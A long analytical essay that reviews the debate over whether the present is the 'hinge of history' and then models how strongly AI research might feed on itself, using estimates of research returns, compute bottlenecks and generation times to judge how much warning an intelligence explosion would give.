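prior odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

The 2019 version gave a prior of 1 in 100,000 that this is the most influential century ever. Raising that to even odds would take evidence about 100,000 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Even if the most influential century were certain to produce such evidence, an ordinary century could have at most about a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing it.

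MacAskill doubted that anyone had evidence nearly this strong. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance favours its hypothesis by a factor of about three, and statisticians call a factor of 100 "decisive". The case that this century is special rested on informal arguments about technologies that did not yet exist, and few outsiders had examined them closely.

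He also estimated how often people would see impressive evidence that they were living at the hinge when they were not. If this happened in just one of the past hundred centuries, the rate would be 1%. He considered this conservative, because people could have had such evidence at the birth of Christianity or Islam, during the Reformation, at the start of the Industrial Revolution and in both world wars. At that rate, the evidence is at most 100 times as probable if we are living at the hinge as if we are not, so it raises a prior probability of 1 in 100,000 to at most about 1 in 1,000.

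This estimate treats all impressive evidence alike. People in 1520 and 1945 had good reasons to think their times decisive, but they did not have machines doing scientific research. Evidence that specific might appear in far fewer than one in a hundred ordinary centuries. But nobody can check this, because a hundred centuries of history are too few to establish a rate of one in 100,000.

### Why a surprising conclusion is suspect

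MacAskill also called the claim "fishy", which is different from improbable. A shuffled deck of cards can land in about 10^68 orders, so any particular order is extremely unlikely, yet someone who sees the cards laid out has no reason to doubt what they see. If the cards come out in perfect order, from the two to the ace of each suit, a sensible person suspects that nobody shuffled them, because that would explain the order and isn't wildly improbable.

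Someone who concludes that they live at the hinge of history may have reasoned badly. Suppose a careful thinker in an ordinary century has a 1% chance of reaching this conclusion by mistake. If only one century in 100,000 is the hinge, about a thousand thinkers will be wrong for every one who is right.

MacAskill gave several reasons why people might overestimate the importance of their own time. Present events are easier to see than future ones, which may involve technologies and institutions nobody has imagined. The Chinese statesman Li Si, for example, urged his ruler to conquer the rival states because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages". People who, like MacAskill, want more work on preventing extinction also have a motive to believe that the danger is unusually high. And people have overestimated the dangers of new technologies before, including trains and bicycles, although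 he admitted that his examples were anecdotal.

These are good reasons for caution, but they depend on the low prior. If one century in twenty were a hinge, most people who concluded that they lived in one would be right, even with the same 1% rate of error.

One response is that this time may be enormously influential even if it isn't the most influential ever. MacAskill replied that some people do claim it is the most influential. In the scenario associated with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, the first superintelligence decides the entire future, so anyone who can't believe that we live at the decisive moment has to reject that scenario, or at least the idea that it will happen soon. But this disbelief gives them much less reason to doubt that AI research will accelerate, since an intelligence explosion need not be decisive.

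MacAskill also considered a restricted claim, that people today are among the most influential of those who will live in the next thousand years. This claim matters more in practice, because nobody can be sure of passing resources on for longer than that. He thought it more plausible but still unlikely. But counted by century, the prior is one in ten, and evidence only three times as probable under the claim as under its negation would raise it to one in four. His argument is therefore much weaker when applied to the next thousand years than to the whole future of the galaxy.

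MacAskill accepted that the present is unusual in ways that make it more likely to be the most influential time. Humanity is small, lives on one planet and can communicate almost instantly, so one person can affect a large share of it. Growth is also exceptionally fast and cannot continue at this rate for long, as Karnofsky also argued. MacAskill reasoned that anyone who thinks it at least 10% likely that the most influential time falls in a period of fast growth should think it at least 10% likely that it falls within the same 10,000 years as the present. But that would not favour this century over the next few. In 2019 he put the probability for this century at between 0.1% and 1%, which he said felt "very made-up and very unstable".

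### The argument from growing knowledge

MacAskill's second argument, which does not depend on a low prior, is that people's power to do good has been rising for centuries, mainly because their knowledge has grown, and should keep rising. If so, the most influential people are still to come.

MacAskill would rather a well-educated European in 1600 had passed his money on to the present than tried to improve the distant future himself. Such a person believed that witches could summon storms and that mice grew out of piles of straw. He knew nothing of most threats to humanity's survival and could have done nothing about them. He also thought slavery natural and the torture of heretics right, so his efforts might have made the distant future worse. MacAskill allowed one possible exception, that people then could shape religions and values that might last for a very long time.

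The comparison with recent times is closer. By 1970, people could have known of some dangers from new technology. But scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and philosophers began to study population ethics seriously only after Parfit's 1984 book. MacAskill listed similar gaps in present knowledge, such as how well civilisation would recover from a disaster and how to weigh a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. If later generations fill these gaps, they should be able to use resources better.

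The researcher Carl Shulman disputed the trend in a comment on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*. Turing, Good and others discussed the dangers of AI when the field was new, and people in the early twentieth century worried about engineered plagues, so someone looking for threats to humanity in 1960 could have found both. They would also have had almost no company in working on them, and founding a field does far more good per person than joining it after hundreds of others. Shulman thought it quite plausible that 1960 was a much better time than the present for direct work on such dangers.

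MacAskill had written that even someone in 1990 would have had little idea how to influence the distant future. He later called this claim "at least too strong, and probably just wrong", though he still wasn't sure that he would have picked out AI in the 1950s. This doesn't undermine his comparison with 1600, but a trend that may have reversed since 1960 is a poor guide to the next century. The argument also assumes that later generations will still be able to influence the future. If one generation locks in its values permanently, the next may be able to change almost nothing, even if it is far wiser.

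### Mogensen's reply

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, rejected both arguments. He first objected that MacAskill was addressing a different claim from Parfit's. Parfit thought the present was decisive because humanity might not survive it. On MacAskill's version, humanity will have an astronomical number of descendants, so anyone who knew that version to be true would have no reason to worry about extinction this century.

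The easy repair of saying only that the expected number of future people is astronomical undermines the argument from the prior. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this century is humanity's last and a 90% chance that a million more centuries follow. If this century is the last, it is certain to be the most influential of those remaining, and if it isn't, the chance is about one in a million. The prior is therefore 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.000001, or slightly over 10%. Dividing one by the expected number of centuries, about 900,000, would wrongly give a prior of 1 in 900,000.

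Mogensen is right about the mathematics, but nearly all of that 10% comes from the possibility that humanity dies out. MacAskill wanted to test the claim that this century is the most influential and that a vast future follows, and the chance of that is still less than one in a million. Mogensen's correction therefore supports Parfit's view more than it supports the view that humanity will survive and remember the present as its turning point.

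Mogensen also noticed that anyone who takes MacAskill's first argument seriously should be suspicious of his second, according to which people today are more influential than anyone before them. At least 100 billion people have already lived, so by the self-sampling assumption, the prior probability that we are among the million most influential of them is at most 1 in 100,000.

His other objections concern the definition of influence. Expected good depends on somebody's beliefs, and MacAskill said that he meant the beliefs of people now. But judged by what we know today, the ignorance of someone in 1600 doesn't reduce the good he could have done, only his chance of choosing well. To fix this, Mogensen suggested asking what that person would have done if he had tried to do the most good, and then using present knowledge to judge the result.

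The distinction between spending and investing is harder to fix. MacAskill counted recruiting more altruists as investment, but he seems to have counted changing a society's values as direct spending. If investment meant any use of resources for the sake of the distant future, longtermists would always be investing and would never have to choose between the two. Mogensen added that even a clear rise in the good done by spending would not show that people should wait, because the good done by investing might have risen just as fast. These objections considerably weaken the argument from growing knowledge, but the argument from the prior would still hold under a clearer definition.

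### Whether being early changes the odds

Ord thought MacAskill's argument depended almost entirely on its prior, and that the prior was wrong. MacAskill had spread the probability evenly over time. Ord argued that it should fall over time, because some decisive events, such as extinction or a permanent lock-in of values, can happen only once. If such an event has a 1% chance of happening in each century until it occurs, the chance that it happens in the coming century is 1%, but the chance that it happens in the hundredth century from now is only 0.37%.

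Nobody knows the chance that something decisive happens in a given century, so Ord estimated it with Laplace's rule of succession. Under this rule, if something has not happened in n periods, the chance that it happens in the next is 1/(n + 2). *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century is 1 in 2,002. Ord then counted by people rather than years, because something decisive has many more chances to happen in a century with billions of people. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which raises the chance to about 5%, or 2.5% with a variant of the rule that he preferred.

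| How many times as probable the evidence is if the claim is true | Result from a prior of 1 in 100,000 | Result from 1 in 40 | Result from 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.003% | 7% | 14% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 72% | 84% |
| 10,000 | 9% | 99.6% | 99.8% |

MacAskill objected that, by Laplace's rule, the first person ever to live should have thought it 50% likely that she was the strongest person in history, even if she knew that billions would follow. The probability the rule gives also depends on whether the count starts with the first humans, the first mammals or the Industrial Revolution. Finally, he pointed out that Ord was discussing a different claim, since an event could decide the future without anyone being able to influence it.

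Ord replied that he would not apply the rule to strength, because one strong person does not prevent a stronger one from being born later. He also objected that MacAskill's method implied, before anyone had looked at the evidence, that extinction or lock-in in the next century was almost impossible. But he conceded that his own method had a serious problem. Measured in centuries, the rule gives humanity only a 1 in 2,001 chance of having got this far without a decisive event.

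Ord seems right that the probability of a century being the decisive one should fall over time. MacAskill agreed that earlier generations deserve more weight, but the two did not agree on how much. One commenter averaged over several simple patterns and gave about 2% to the next ten centuries together, or 0.2% per century if spread evenly. Evidence that is 100 times more likely if a century is decisive than if it is not would raise that to about 17%, which is far from certain but too high to ignore safely.

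Shulman gave two more reasons for favouring early times. A given amount of resources is a larger share of the total in a small civilisation than in one spread across a galaxy. And if the world has even a one in a thousand chance each year of settling into a permanent state, it will almost certainly do so well within a million years. MacAskill called these considerations powerful and said that he should have included them. His only reply was that they do not apply if people cannot influence the distant future until much later, such as when they have computers the size of solar systems.

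The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued that the surprising thing is being early. If a trillion trillion people will live, the chance of being among roughly the first hundred billion is about one in ten trillion. MacAskill already accepts that coincidence, because he claims that an astronomical number of people are still to come. Roughly one in ten of those first hundred billion is alive today, so also belonging to their most influential generation adds little to the coincidence. I find this the most persuasive of the replies. But if being so early is incredible, perhaps the future is not as long as it seems, or we are not really as early in history as we appear to be.

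### The doomsday argument

The physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed the first of these possibilities into the doomsday argument. Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, works through a simple version:

1. Suppose that either 100 billion people will ever live or 100 trillion will.
2. The outlook is good, so you give the long future a probability of 95% and the short one 5%.
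3. You are about the 60 billionth person to be born.
4. By the self-sampling assumption, the chance of having exactly that place is one in 100 billion if the future is short and one in 100 trillion if it is long, so your place is 1,000 times as probable if the future is short.
5. The odds of 19 to 1 in favour of the long future become odds of about 53 to 1 against it, and the probability of the short future rises from 5% to about 98%.

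Few people accept this argument, but its critics disagree about what is wrong with it. Bostrom objected that the result depends on which group a person treats themselves as a random sample from. Others add the self-indication assumption, which gives a world with more observers a proportionally higher prior probability. The long future contains 1,000 times as many people, so it starts with 1,000 times as much weight, which exactly cancels the lower probability of being born this early in it.

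The second principle also has an odd consequence. Bostrom imagined physicists choosing between two theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers in the universe as the other. A philosopher tells them they don't need to run the experiment because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times as likely, but hardly anyone thinks she should be so confident.

Mogensen offers an answer to both puzzles. The philosopher knows that she is here, now, in a place that would contain exactly one person on either theory. She was less likely to end up there in a universe with more people, which cancels the extra weight that the second principle gave to the larger population. The same applies to someone wondering about humanity's future. Her location also implies that she was born before anyone who exists only if the future is long, so she learns nothing more from her exact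 place in the order of births.

Mogensen then showed that the argument might return in another form. Suppose that 10 billion people live during the time of perils, and that all of them are more important than anyone who comes later. Being one of them is 1,000 times as probable if the future is short, so the probability of a short future again rises from 5% to 98%. Mogensen thinks that a person's importance is new evidence, because she cannot infer it from being here and now. The second principle cannot cancel this new evidence, because it has already been used to cancel the evidence from her location.

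I doubt that this works. The same 10 billion people live through the time of perils whether the future is short or long. Someone who accepts the second principle can count everyone who shares all of her evidence, including her importance, and will get the same number in both cases, so nothing is left to favour the short future. People who accept only the self-sampling assumption can't give this reply, so both versions of the doomsday argument are a serious problem for them.

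Mogensen leaned instead towards doubting that we are important. If slow and complicated institutions cancel out anything a person does about the risk of extinction, people today may be as powerless as triceratops were against the asteroid. MacAskill's conclusion is similar, but he used it to argue that others will have more influence later. A short future would also explain why we seem so important, and the self-sampling assumption alone does not settle which explanation is right.

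Someone who accepts a doomsday argument can still think the future has high expected value. In the astrophysicist Richard Gott's version, there is a 1% chance that we are among the first 1% of people, a one in a million chance that we are among the first millionth, and so on. Ord pointed out that a future with ten times as many people is about a tenth as likely, so each tenfold increase in size adds about the same amount to the expected number of people, which is therefore infinite. But the expected number is finite if there is any limit on how many people can exist.

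### The simulation argument

The second possibility is that we only seem to live at the hinge of history. If later civilisations can simulate their ancestors, they would probably choose the most important periods, just as historians today study the Industrial Revolution more than fourth-century Indonesia. Most people who seem to live at the hinge of history might then be simulations. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill argued that this would weaken the case for trying to prevent extinction, because a simulated world probably has a short future and its makers could run another. He left this argument out of his 2020 paper.

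He was reluctant to rely on the simulation argument even in 2019. To explain why we seem to live at the most important time ever, he preferred the duller idea that some of the arguments for this are not very good. The simulation argument also works only if later civilisations run enormous numbers of simulations and the people inside them are conscious.

Shulman argued that people who seem to be at the hinge of history should act as if they really are, even if they are probably simulations. Suppose that the real people at the hinge can influence 10^60 future people, and that their descendants simulate each of them 10^50 times. Someone who seems to be at the hinge then has only about one chance in 10^50 of being the real one. But if she and her copies all reason in the same way, they will all make the same choice, and the real one's choice will affect 10^60 people.

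A commenter noted that the answer depends on one's theory of rational choice. If someone considers only the effects of her own act, she should multiply 10^60 by her tiny chance of being real, which leaves an expected influence on ten billion people, far fewer but still a great many. She might have a larger expected influence by acting as if she lived at a slightly less important time, which would be simulated less often. The simulation argument can therefore change what someone should do, but only with particular numbers and a particular theory of choice.

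### What MacAskill thinks now

MacAskill now works on preparing for AGI. In a 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours asked him about his old scepticism, under a heading that called him "wrong(ish)" about the hinge of history. He answered by contrasting the outside view with the inside view. Taking the outside view means assuming that the present is probably ordinary and that broad trends will continue. Taking the inside view means studying how a particular process works and accepting whatever conclusion follows, as some people did with the exponential spread of the coronavirus in early 2020.

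He had been informally comparing the two since he wrote his sceptical article. He said the inside view, at least as some people he knew practised it, "just has consistently had the right answer", and gave as examples the pandemic, the date of the vaccine, solar power and progress in AI. He also said the evidence about AI had improved greatly because researchers could now test how well AI does machine learning research. He thought the next five or ten years "really are a special time" because investment in AI was growing from a tiny share of the economy to quite a large one, which can happen only once.

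*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a few years and force people to make many hard-to-reverse decisions. In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, from the same year, he put the chance that an intelligence explosion starts within ten years at "over 1 in 3". But he told 80,000 Hours that superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, did not share many of his views.

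Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), also by MacAskill, comes closest to a new answer. He expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how much is still undecided, to fall by about a third this century. Societies have always changed, but he thinks they could still settle, as a roulette ball does after moving unpredictably. People have never been able to control the future for long because they die and cannot choose their successors' values. With advanced AI, a government could build institutions that enforce the same constitution indefinitely.

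At most three centuries can each be expected to settle a third of what is now undecided, so by this measure MacAskill now ranks this century among the three most decisive from now on. He has not quite accepted the claim he rejected in 2020, because a century can decide a great deal without giving each person much power over the result. But his new position is a very large change for someone who began with a prior of 1 in 100,000. A few good forecasts about vaccines and solar panels could not overcome such a low prior, so the change makes sense only if he now gives that prior much less weight.

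## Whether AI research would feed on itself fast enough, and how much warning that leaves

MacAskill now thinks the best way to judge AI is to study how the process works. For an intelligence explosion, that mostly means working out how strongly AI progress would speed up AI research. Economists summarise this feedback in a number called the returns to research effort, or r, which compares how fast AI progress enlarges the research workforce with how fast ideas get harder to find. Thorstad expected a slowdown mainly because ideas get harder to find. The value of r also largely determines how much time people would have between noticing an acceleration and facing an extreme one.

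### The feedback equation

Chan and colleagues use a model that economists developed to study innovation. In it, A is the quality of AI software. If a new version needs half as much computing power to do the same work, A has doubled. E is the amount of research labour, whether people or AI systems supply it. The argument has four steps:

1. Software improves at the rate dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ. The exponent λ (lambda) says how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if they duplicate each other's work, λ is lower. The exponent β (beta) says how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a larger β, the same researchers achieve a smaller percentage improvement as the software gets better.
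2. Once AI does all the research, E is proportional to A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers.
3. Putting A in place of E gives dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β), where c is a constant. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, c × A^(λ−β).
4. The growth rate therefore rises as software improves if λ is greater than β, or in other words if r = λ/β is greater than 1. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate, and if r is less than 1, it fades.

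The second step is less certain if AI researchers become more intelligent rather than more numerous. Chan and colleagues then have to assume that a given gain in training efficiency has the same effect as adding a proportional number of researchers, which they admit is questionable.

In their worked example, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.4. The difference between the exponents is 0.39, and each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before. At the recent pace of software progress, the first takes 4.5 months. The second then takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and the ninth about two weeks. Progress becomes ten times as fast after log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5, doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine, which take

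4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

If software progress became ten times as fast, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. AI progress as a whole would speed up less, because some of it comes from adding chips. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that software accounts for half of recent progress. If so, and if the supply of chips kept growing at its usual rate, AI progress as a whole would be about 5.5 times as fast.

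The result is very different if r is below 1. For example, if β stays at 1.01 and λ falls until r is 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. The same nine doublings then take more than six years, and progress never reaches twice its starting speed.

But an r below 1 does not rule out an intelligence explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense. Their example starts at today's pace, whereas replacing thousands of human researchers with millions of AI ones might raise the pace immediately. Suppose the pace rose tenfold when AI took over all the research, and r was 0.8. Progress would slow from then on, but the first year would still produce about four years' worth of software progress at today's pace.

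### How well anyone knows r

Chan and colleagues took their exponents from Ho and Whitfill, who estimated r in a 2025 post for Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting papers in three fields of AI, and compared it with how fast software in each field had become more efficient. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) made a new estimate and compared it with earlier ones, including those from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Forethought's later simulation, and a study of chess programs by Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Ho.

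| Estimate | What the data cover | Range for r |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | 0.38–2.71 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.07–3.21 |
| Forethought, first report | Several areas of software | 1–4 |
| Forethought, simulation | Computer vision | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | AI efficiency and growth in laboratory staff | 0.45–2.52 |

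Two of Ho and Whitfill's three 90% intervals for r include values below 1. The interval for language models, the most relevant of the three, does not. But Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring research effort by the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing budget instead of by papers, and their figures for that method give an r of about 0.96. Whether the estimate for language models implies an explosion therefore depends on how research effort is measured.

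The estimates of r could be too high or too low. Companies were adding chips rapidly throughout the period, so some gains credited to better software may have come from more computing power, which would make r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make to a model after its main training, which would make r too low. Counting papers in one field also misses ideas borrowed from others. Language models, for example, rely on residual connections, which came largely from computer vision.

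The 17-month estimate uses a λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of progress, as if they never got in each other's way. Ho and Whitfill call this unrealistic, but hope that r, the ratio of λ to β, is more reliable than either number alone. The time to a tenfold speed-up depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio. If r stays the same but λ falls to 1, the speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. This is still very fast, so the unrealistic λ matters much less than the doubt about whether r is above 1.

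### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers would need chips to test their ideas, and the equation above leaves this out. Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two-thirds of research spending goes on computing. Under a standard assumption about how labour and computing combine, increasing labour alone by 1% would increase total research effort by only a third of 1%. This divides all their central estimates of r by three, which puts them below 1. With the same correction, the nine doublings in Chan and colleagues' example would take more than twenty years.

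That correction assumes that researchers can partly make up for a shortage of chips, for example by choosing their experiments more carefully. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far they can, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Researchers' pay rose relative to the price of computing over that period. If companies responded by using a lot more computing per employee, that would suggest researchers and computing can easily replace each other.

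Economists express this as an elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage rise in computing per employee when employees become 1% more expensive relative to computing. With an elasticity above 1, plentiful AI labour could make up for fixed computing power, and an explosion would be possible if the returns to research were high enough, while below 1 the shortage of computing power would eventually hold progress back. Whitfill and Wu's first estimate was 2.58, which is in the range that would allow an explosion.

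Whitfill and Wu then considered that researchers might need experiments almost as large as the leading models, and that these experiments had become far more expensive as the models grew. When they counted these large experiments instead of raw computing power, the elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but this one was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments, so an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improved. They find this implausible, because human researchers could then set off an explosion by themselves.

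The same 27 observations therefore support opposite conclusions. The second result is particularly fragile because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing and assumed that it was always a third of the computing used for training. That assumption fixed the number of large experiments in advance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate for OpenAI in 2024 in which about 90% of research computing went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Whitfill and Wu's method still works with the wrong ratio if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

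In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson considers it crucial whether the most important improvements carry over from small models to large ones. If they do, AI researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on small models, which need little computing power. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones. History gives less support to this idea, because several of the best algorithms showed their full value only at large scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough computing power to exploit them. In that case, AI would stop improving if the supply of chips stopped growing, however good the algorithms became.

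But companies may have found algorithms that suit large amounts of computing because they kept buying more chips and had little reason to look for algorithms that improve results without them. An AI told to improve itself on a fixed number of chips would have a strong incentive to search for these. This is a good reply to the historical evidence, although it only shows that such algorithms might exist.

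Even a moderate shortage of computing could prevent a tenfold speed-up. Forethought's limit of about thirtyfold, which applies however many AI researchers there are, assumes an elasticity of substitution between labour and computing of about 0.83. At 0.5, with equal weight on each, the same formula limits the speed-up to twofold. Forethought quotes Epoch AI's view that there is no good estimate of how strongly experiments and insight depend on each other in AI research. This seems to be the biggest gap in the debate, because a plausible change in the elasticity turns an explosion into a modest improvement.

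### Work that AI cannot take over

AI might also be much better at some parts of research than at others, which would leave the kind of bottleneck that Thorstad described. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates as AI improves the parts it is good at, then slows as the other parts come to limit it. Until it slows, a growth spurt could look exactly like the start of an explosion.

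In a test by METR, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. They found improvements cheaply at first, but spending more than a few thousand dollars on a run brought hardly any more. Human contributors, at an estimated cost of about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, ran out of ideas much more slowly. The test covered one narrow task, and the curve of the agents' gains against spending comes from a single run, so it is only a hint that early gains from AI may not last.

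*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also estimates how close the feedback is to sustaining itself before full automation. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and calculates that the feedback would sustain itself if each extra point made research 15% more productive. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached this threshold if switching models had made its research 15% more productive.

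Each point of improvement in Claude seems to raise engineers' productivity by less than 15%. Claude improved by 16 points between February 2025 and Opus 4.8, which at 15% per point, compounded, would have made Anthropic's engineers about nine times as productive. In a survey, they said AI had made them about four times as productive, which works out at 9% per point. The true gain was probably smaller, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

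But the 9% is an average, and the benefit of each point has probably been growing. If the first eight points had added only 3% each, the last eight would have had to add about 15% each to produce the same fourfold gain. Someone looking only at the average could therefore miss when the feedback became strong enough. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts that the threshold may be near and recommends continually measuring the benefit of each point.

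Tadepalli divides progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, how much research a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks. Both have to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, a company gets more AI researchers, but they have to wait for people to finish the tasks AI can't do. If only capability improves, the same AI workforce has to cover more tasks.

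Tadepalli estimated AI's capability by combining the growth in the length of tasks it can complete with the lengths of 96 tasks from METR's test. By this estimate, each time the length of tasks AI can complete doubles, it automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. This assumes that AI research has the same mix of long and short tasks as METR's test. If more of the tasks are long, each doubling would automate less, down to about 30% at the edge of the range Tadepalli considers.

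Tadepalli calculates separate returns for progress in capability and in efficiency, and both must exceed 1 for an explosion. The best estimate is 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency, so lowering the efficiency figure by 7% would prevent an explosion in the model. When Tadepalli varied the inputs at random within plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases. Explosions occurred in 85% of the fifth of cases with the fastest efficiency progress, and in none of the slowest fifth.

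Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out computing power for experiments, which could easily make an explosion less likely, and the possibility that AI will choose research directions far better than any person can, which could make one more likely. The finding that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of cases seems more useful than the 49% figure. The length of tasks that AI can complete is a good sign that automation is approaching, but it may be a poor sign of whether an explosion will follow. How quickly AI of a given quality is getting cheaper to run may be a better one.

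### The time between generations

When r is above 1, the feedback equation has a vertical asymptote, a date on which software quality becomes infinite. In Chan and colleagues' example, that date is about 19 months after full automation. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects quality to literally become infinite. They expect some limit to stop the process first, but think the curve might describe a large part of the rise.

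Ord objects that the equation treats improvement as continuous, whereas AI improves in cycles. Developers have to design, train and test one system before it can help to build the next. He calls the length of a cycle the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of cycles can fit before any given date. Each cycle adds a finite gain, so the total gain by then can't be infinite, however large each one is.

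A true vertical asymptote therefore requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. If the first generation takes 24 months, the next 12, then 6, then 3 and so on, they all fit into 48 months. But if the generations take 12 months, then 6, 4, 3 and so on (12 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4), their total length grows without limit, and there is no asymptote even though the generation time still approaches zero. When the generation time does shrink fast enough, the gain from each generation can be small, as long as the gains add up without limit.

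Training and experiments will always take some time, which makes the most extreme kind of explosion much less likely. This is less reassuring about the dangerous kinds, because growth can be faster than exponential without ever approaching infinity. Ord thinks this is the more likely outcome if the feedback is strong. He describes a plausible sequence in which automation shortens the cycles and progress accelerates. The cycles then reach a minimum length and progress settles at a much higher steady rate, until AI approaches some limit and levels off.

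In that sequence, each generation brings the same percentage improvement, so progress speeds up only as much as the cycles shorten. If a cycle takes three months today, a tenfold speed-up would require nine-day cycles. Chan and colleagues' example has a similar problem, because its ninth doubling takes about two weeks, while training a leading model can take three months or more. At that pace, software quality would have to double six times during a single training run.

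Companies could avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one. In its first report, Forethought concludes that long training runs and fixed computing power would slow progress, but that there are plausible ways around both. Chan and colleagues agree that such methods exist, but say it is unclear how far they can go. Without them, each new model would have to be a much larger improvement on the last. That would leave less warning, because there would be fewer models between an ordinary one and an extremely powerful one. Ord worries that society would lose the chance to learn from the harm done by AI of intermediate ability.

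A sudden increase in the number of AI researchers could also be hard to coordinate. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that research is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of dividing up their work and combining the results. Companies have begun to build tools for this, including teams of AI agents, but these tools might not keep up if the number of AI researchers grew a hundredfold in a year. The feedback equation leaves out this limit, so it implies that an unlimited number of researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes.

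### From a noticeable speed-up to an extreme one

The feedback equation also gives a simple rule for how much warning there would be. If T is the time from full automation to the vertical asymptote, progress reaches m times its starting speed after T × (1 − 1/m). It reaches double speed at 0.5 × T and ten times the starting speed at 0.9 × T, so the time between the two is 0.4 × T. The table shows the results when β is 1.01 and the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, as in Chan and colleagues' example. The 4.5 months includes any acceleration during that doubling.

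| r | Months until progress is twice as fast | Months until it is ten times as fast | Months between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Never | Never | – |
| 1.07 | 47 | 85 | 38 |
| 1.2 | 17 | 31 | 14 |
| 1.39 | 9.5 | 17 | 7.6 |
| 1.89 | 4.9 | 8.7 | 3.9 |
| 3.21 | 2.9 | 5.1 | 2.3 |

The 1.39 row uses Chan and colleagues' example, and the 1.89 row uses Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models. At Tadepalli's 1.07, more than three years would pass between a doubling of speed and a tenfold increase. Companies would build many new data centres in that time, so a calculation that holds computing power fixed would no longer apply.

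Measuring progress would take up some of these months. Suppose a company averages its progress over three months and publishes the result six weeks later. The average would show a doubling about six weeks after it happened, and the public would learn of it six weeks after that. With r at 1.39, this leaves four to five months before progress is ten times as fast. At 1.89 it leaves less than one month, and at 3.21 progress would already be ten times as fast by the time of the announcement.

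Governments would have more time to respond if they acted on a smaller speed-up. With r at 1.39, progress takes nearly 11 months to go from 1.5 times its starting speed to ten times. But a company could also reach 1.5 times its old speed by hiring more people or buying more chips, so governments that acted this early would face more false alarms.

People would also struggle to tell which row of the table applied. With r at 1.07, the second doubling of software quality takes only about six days less than the first, and no existing measure of AI progress is precise enough to detect that. With r at 1.89, the second doubling takes little more than half as long as the first, which would be obvious. People would therefore recognise strong feedback quickly, but they would have little time to respond. Weak feedback would leave them years, though it might go unnoticed for much of that time.

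The months in the table start at full automation, which no company has reached, so the doubling of pace that Anthropic has measured is not the doubling in the table. Partial automation should give some earlier warning, but how much depends on whether AI takes over the remaining work gradually or all at once. If the last few tasks were holding everything else back, automating them could speed up research greatly within weeks, and the table's orderly progression from twice to ten times as fast would not occur.

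People could gain more time by estimating the strength of the feedback before AI research is fully automated. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes a cheaper version that uses AI systems in place of human researchers, or asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. Ord wants companies to report their generation times. A company could start any of these now, and a government that knew r was close to 1.9 would have good reason to act before progress doubled in speed.

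## What measurements inside AI companies can and cannot show

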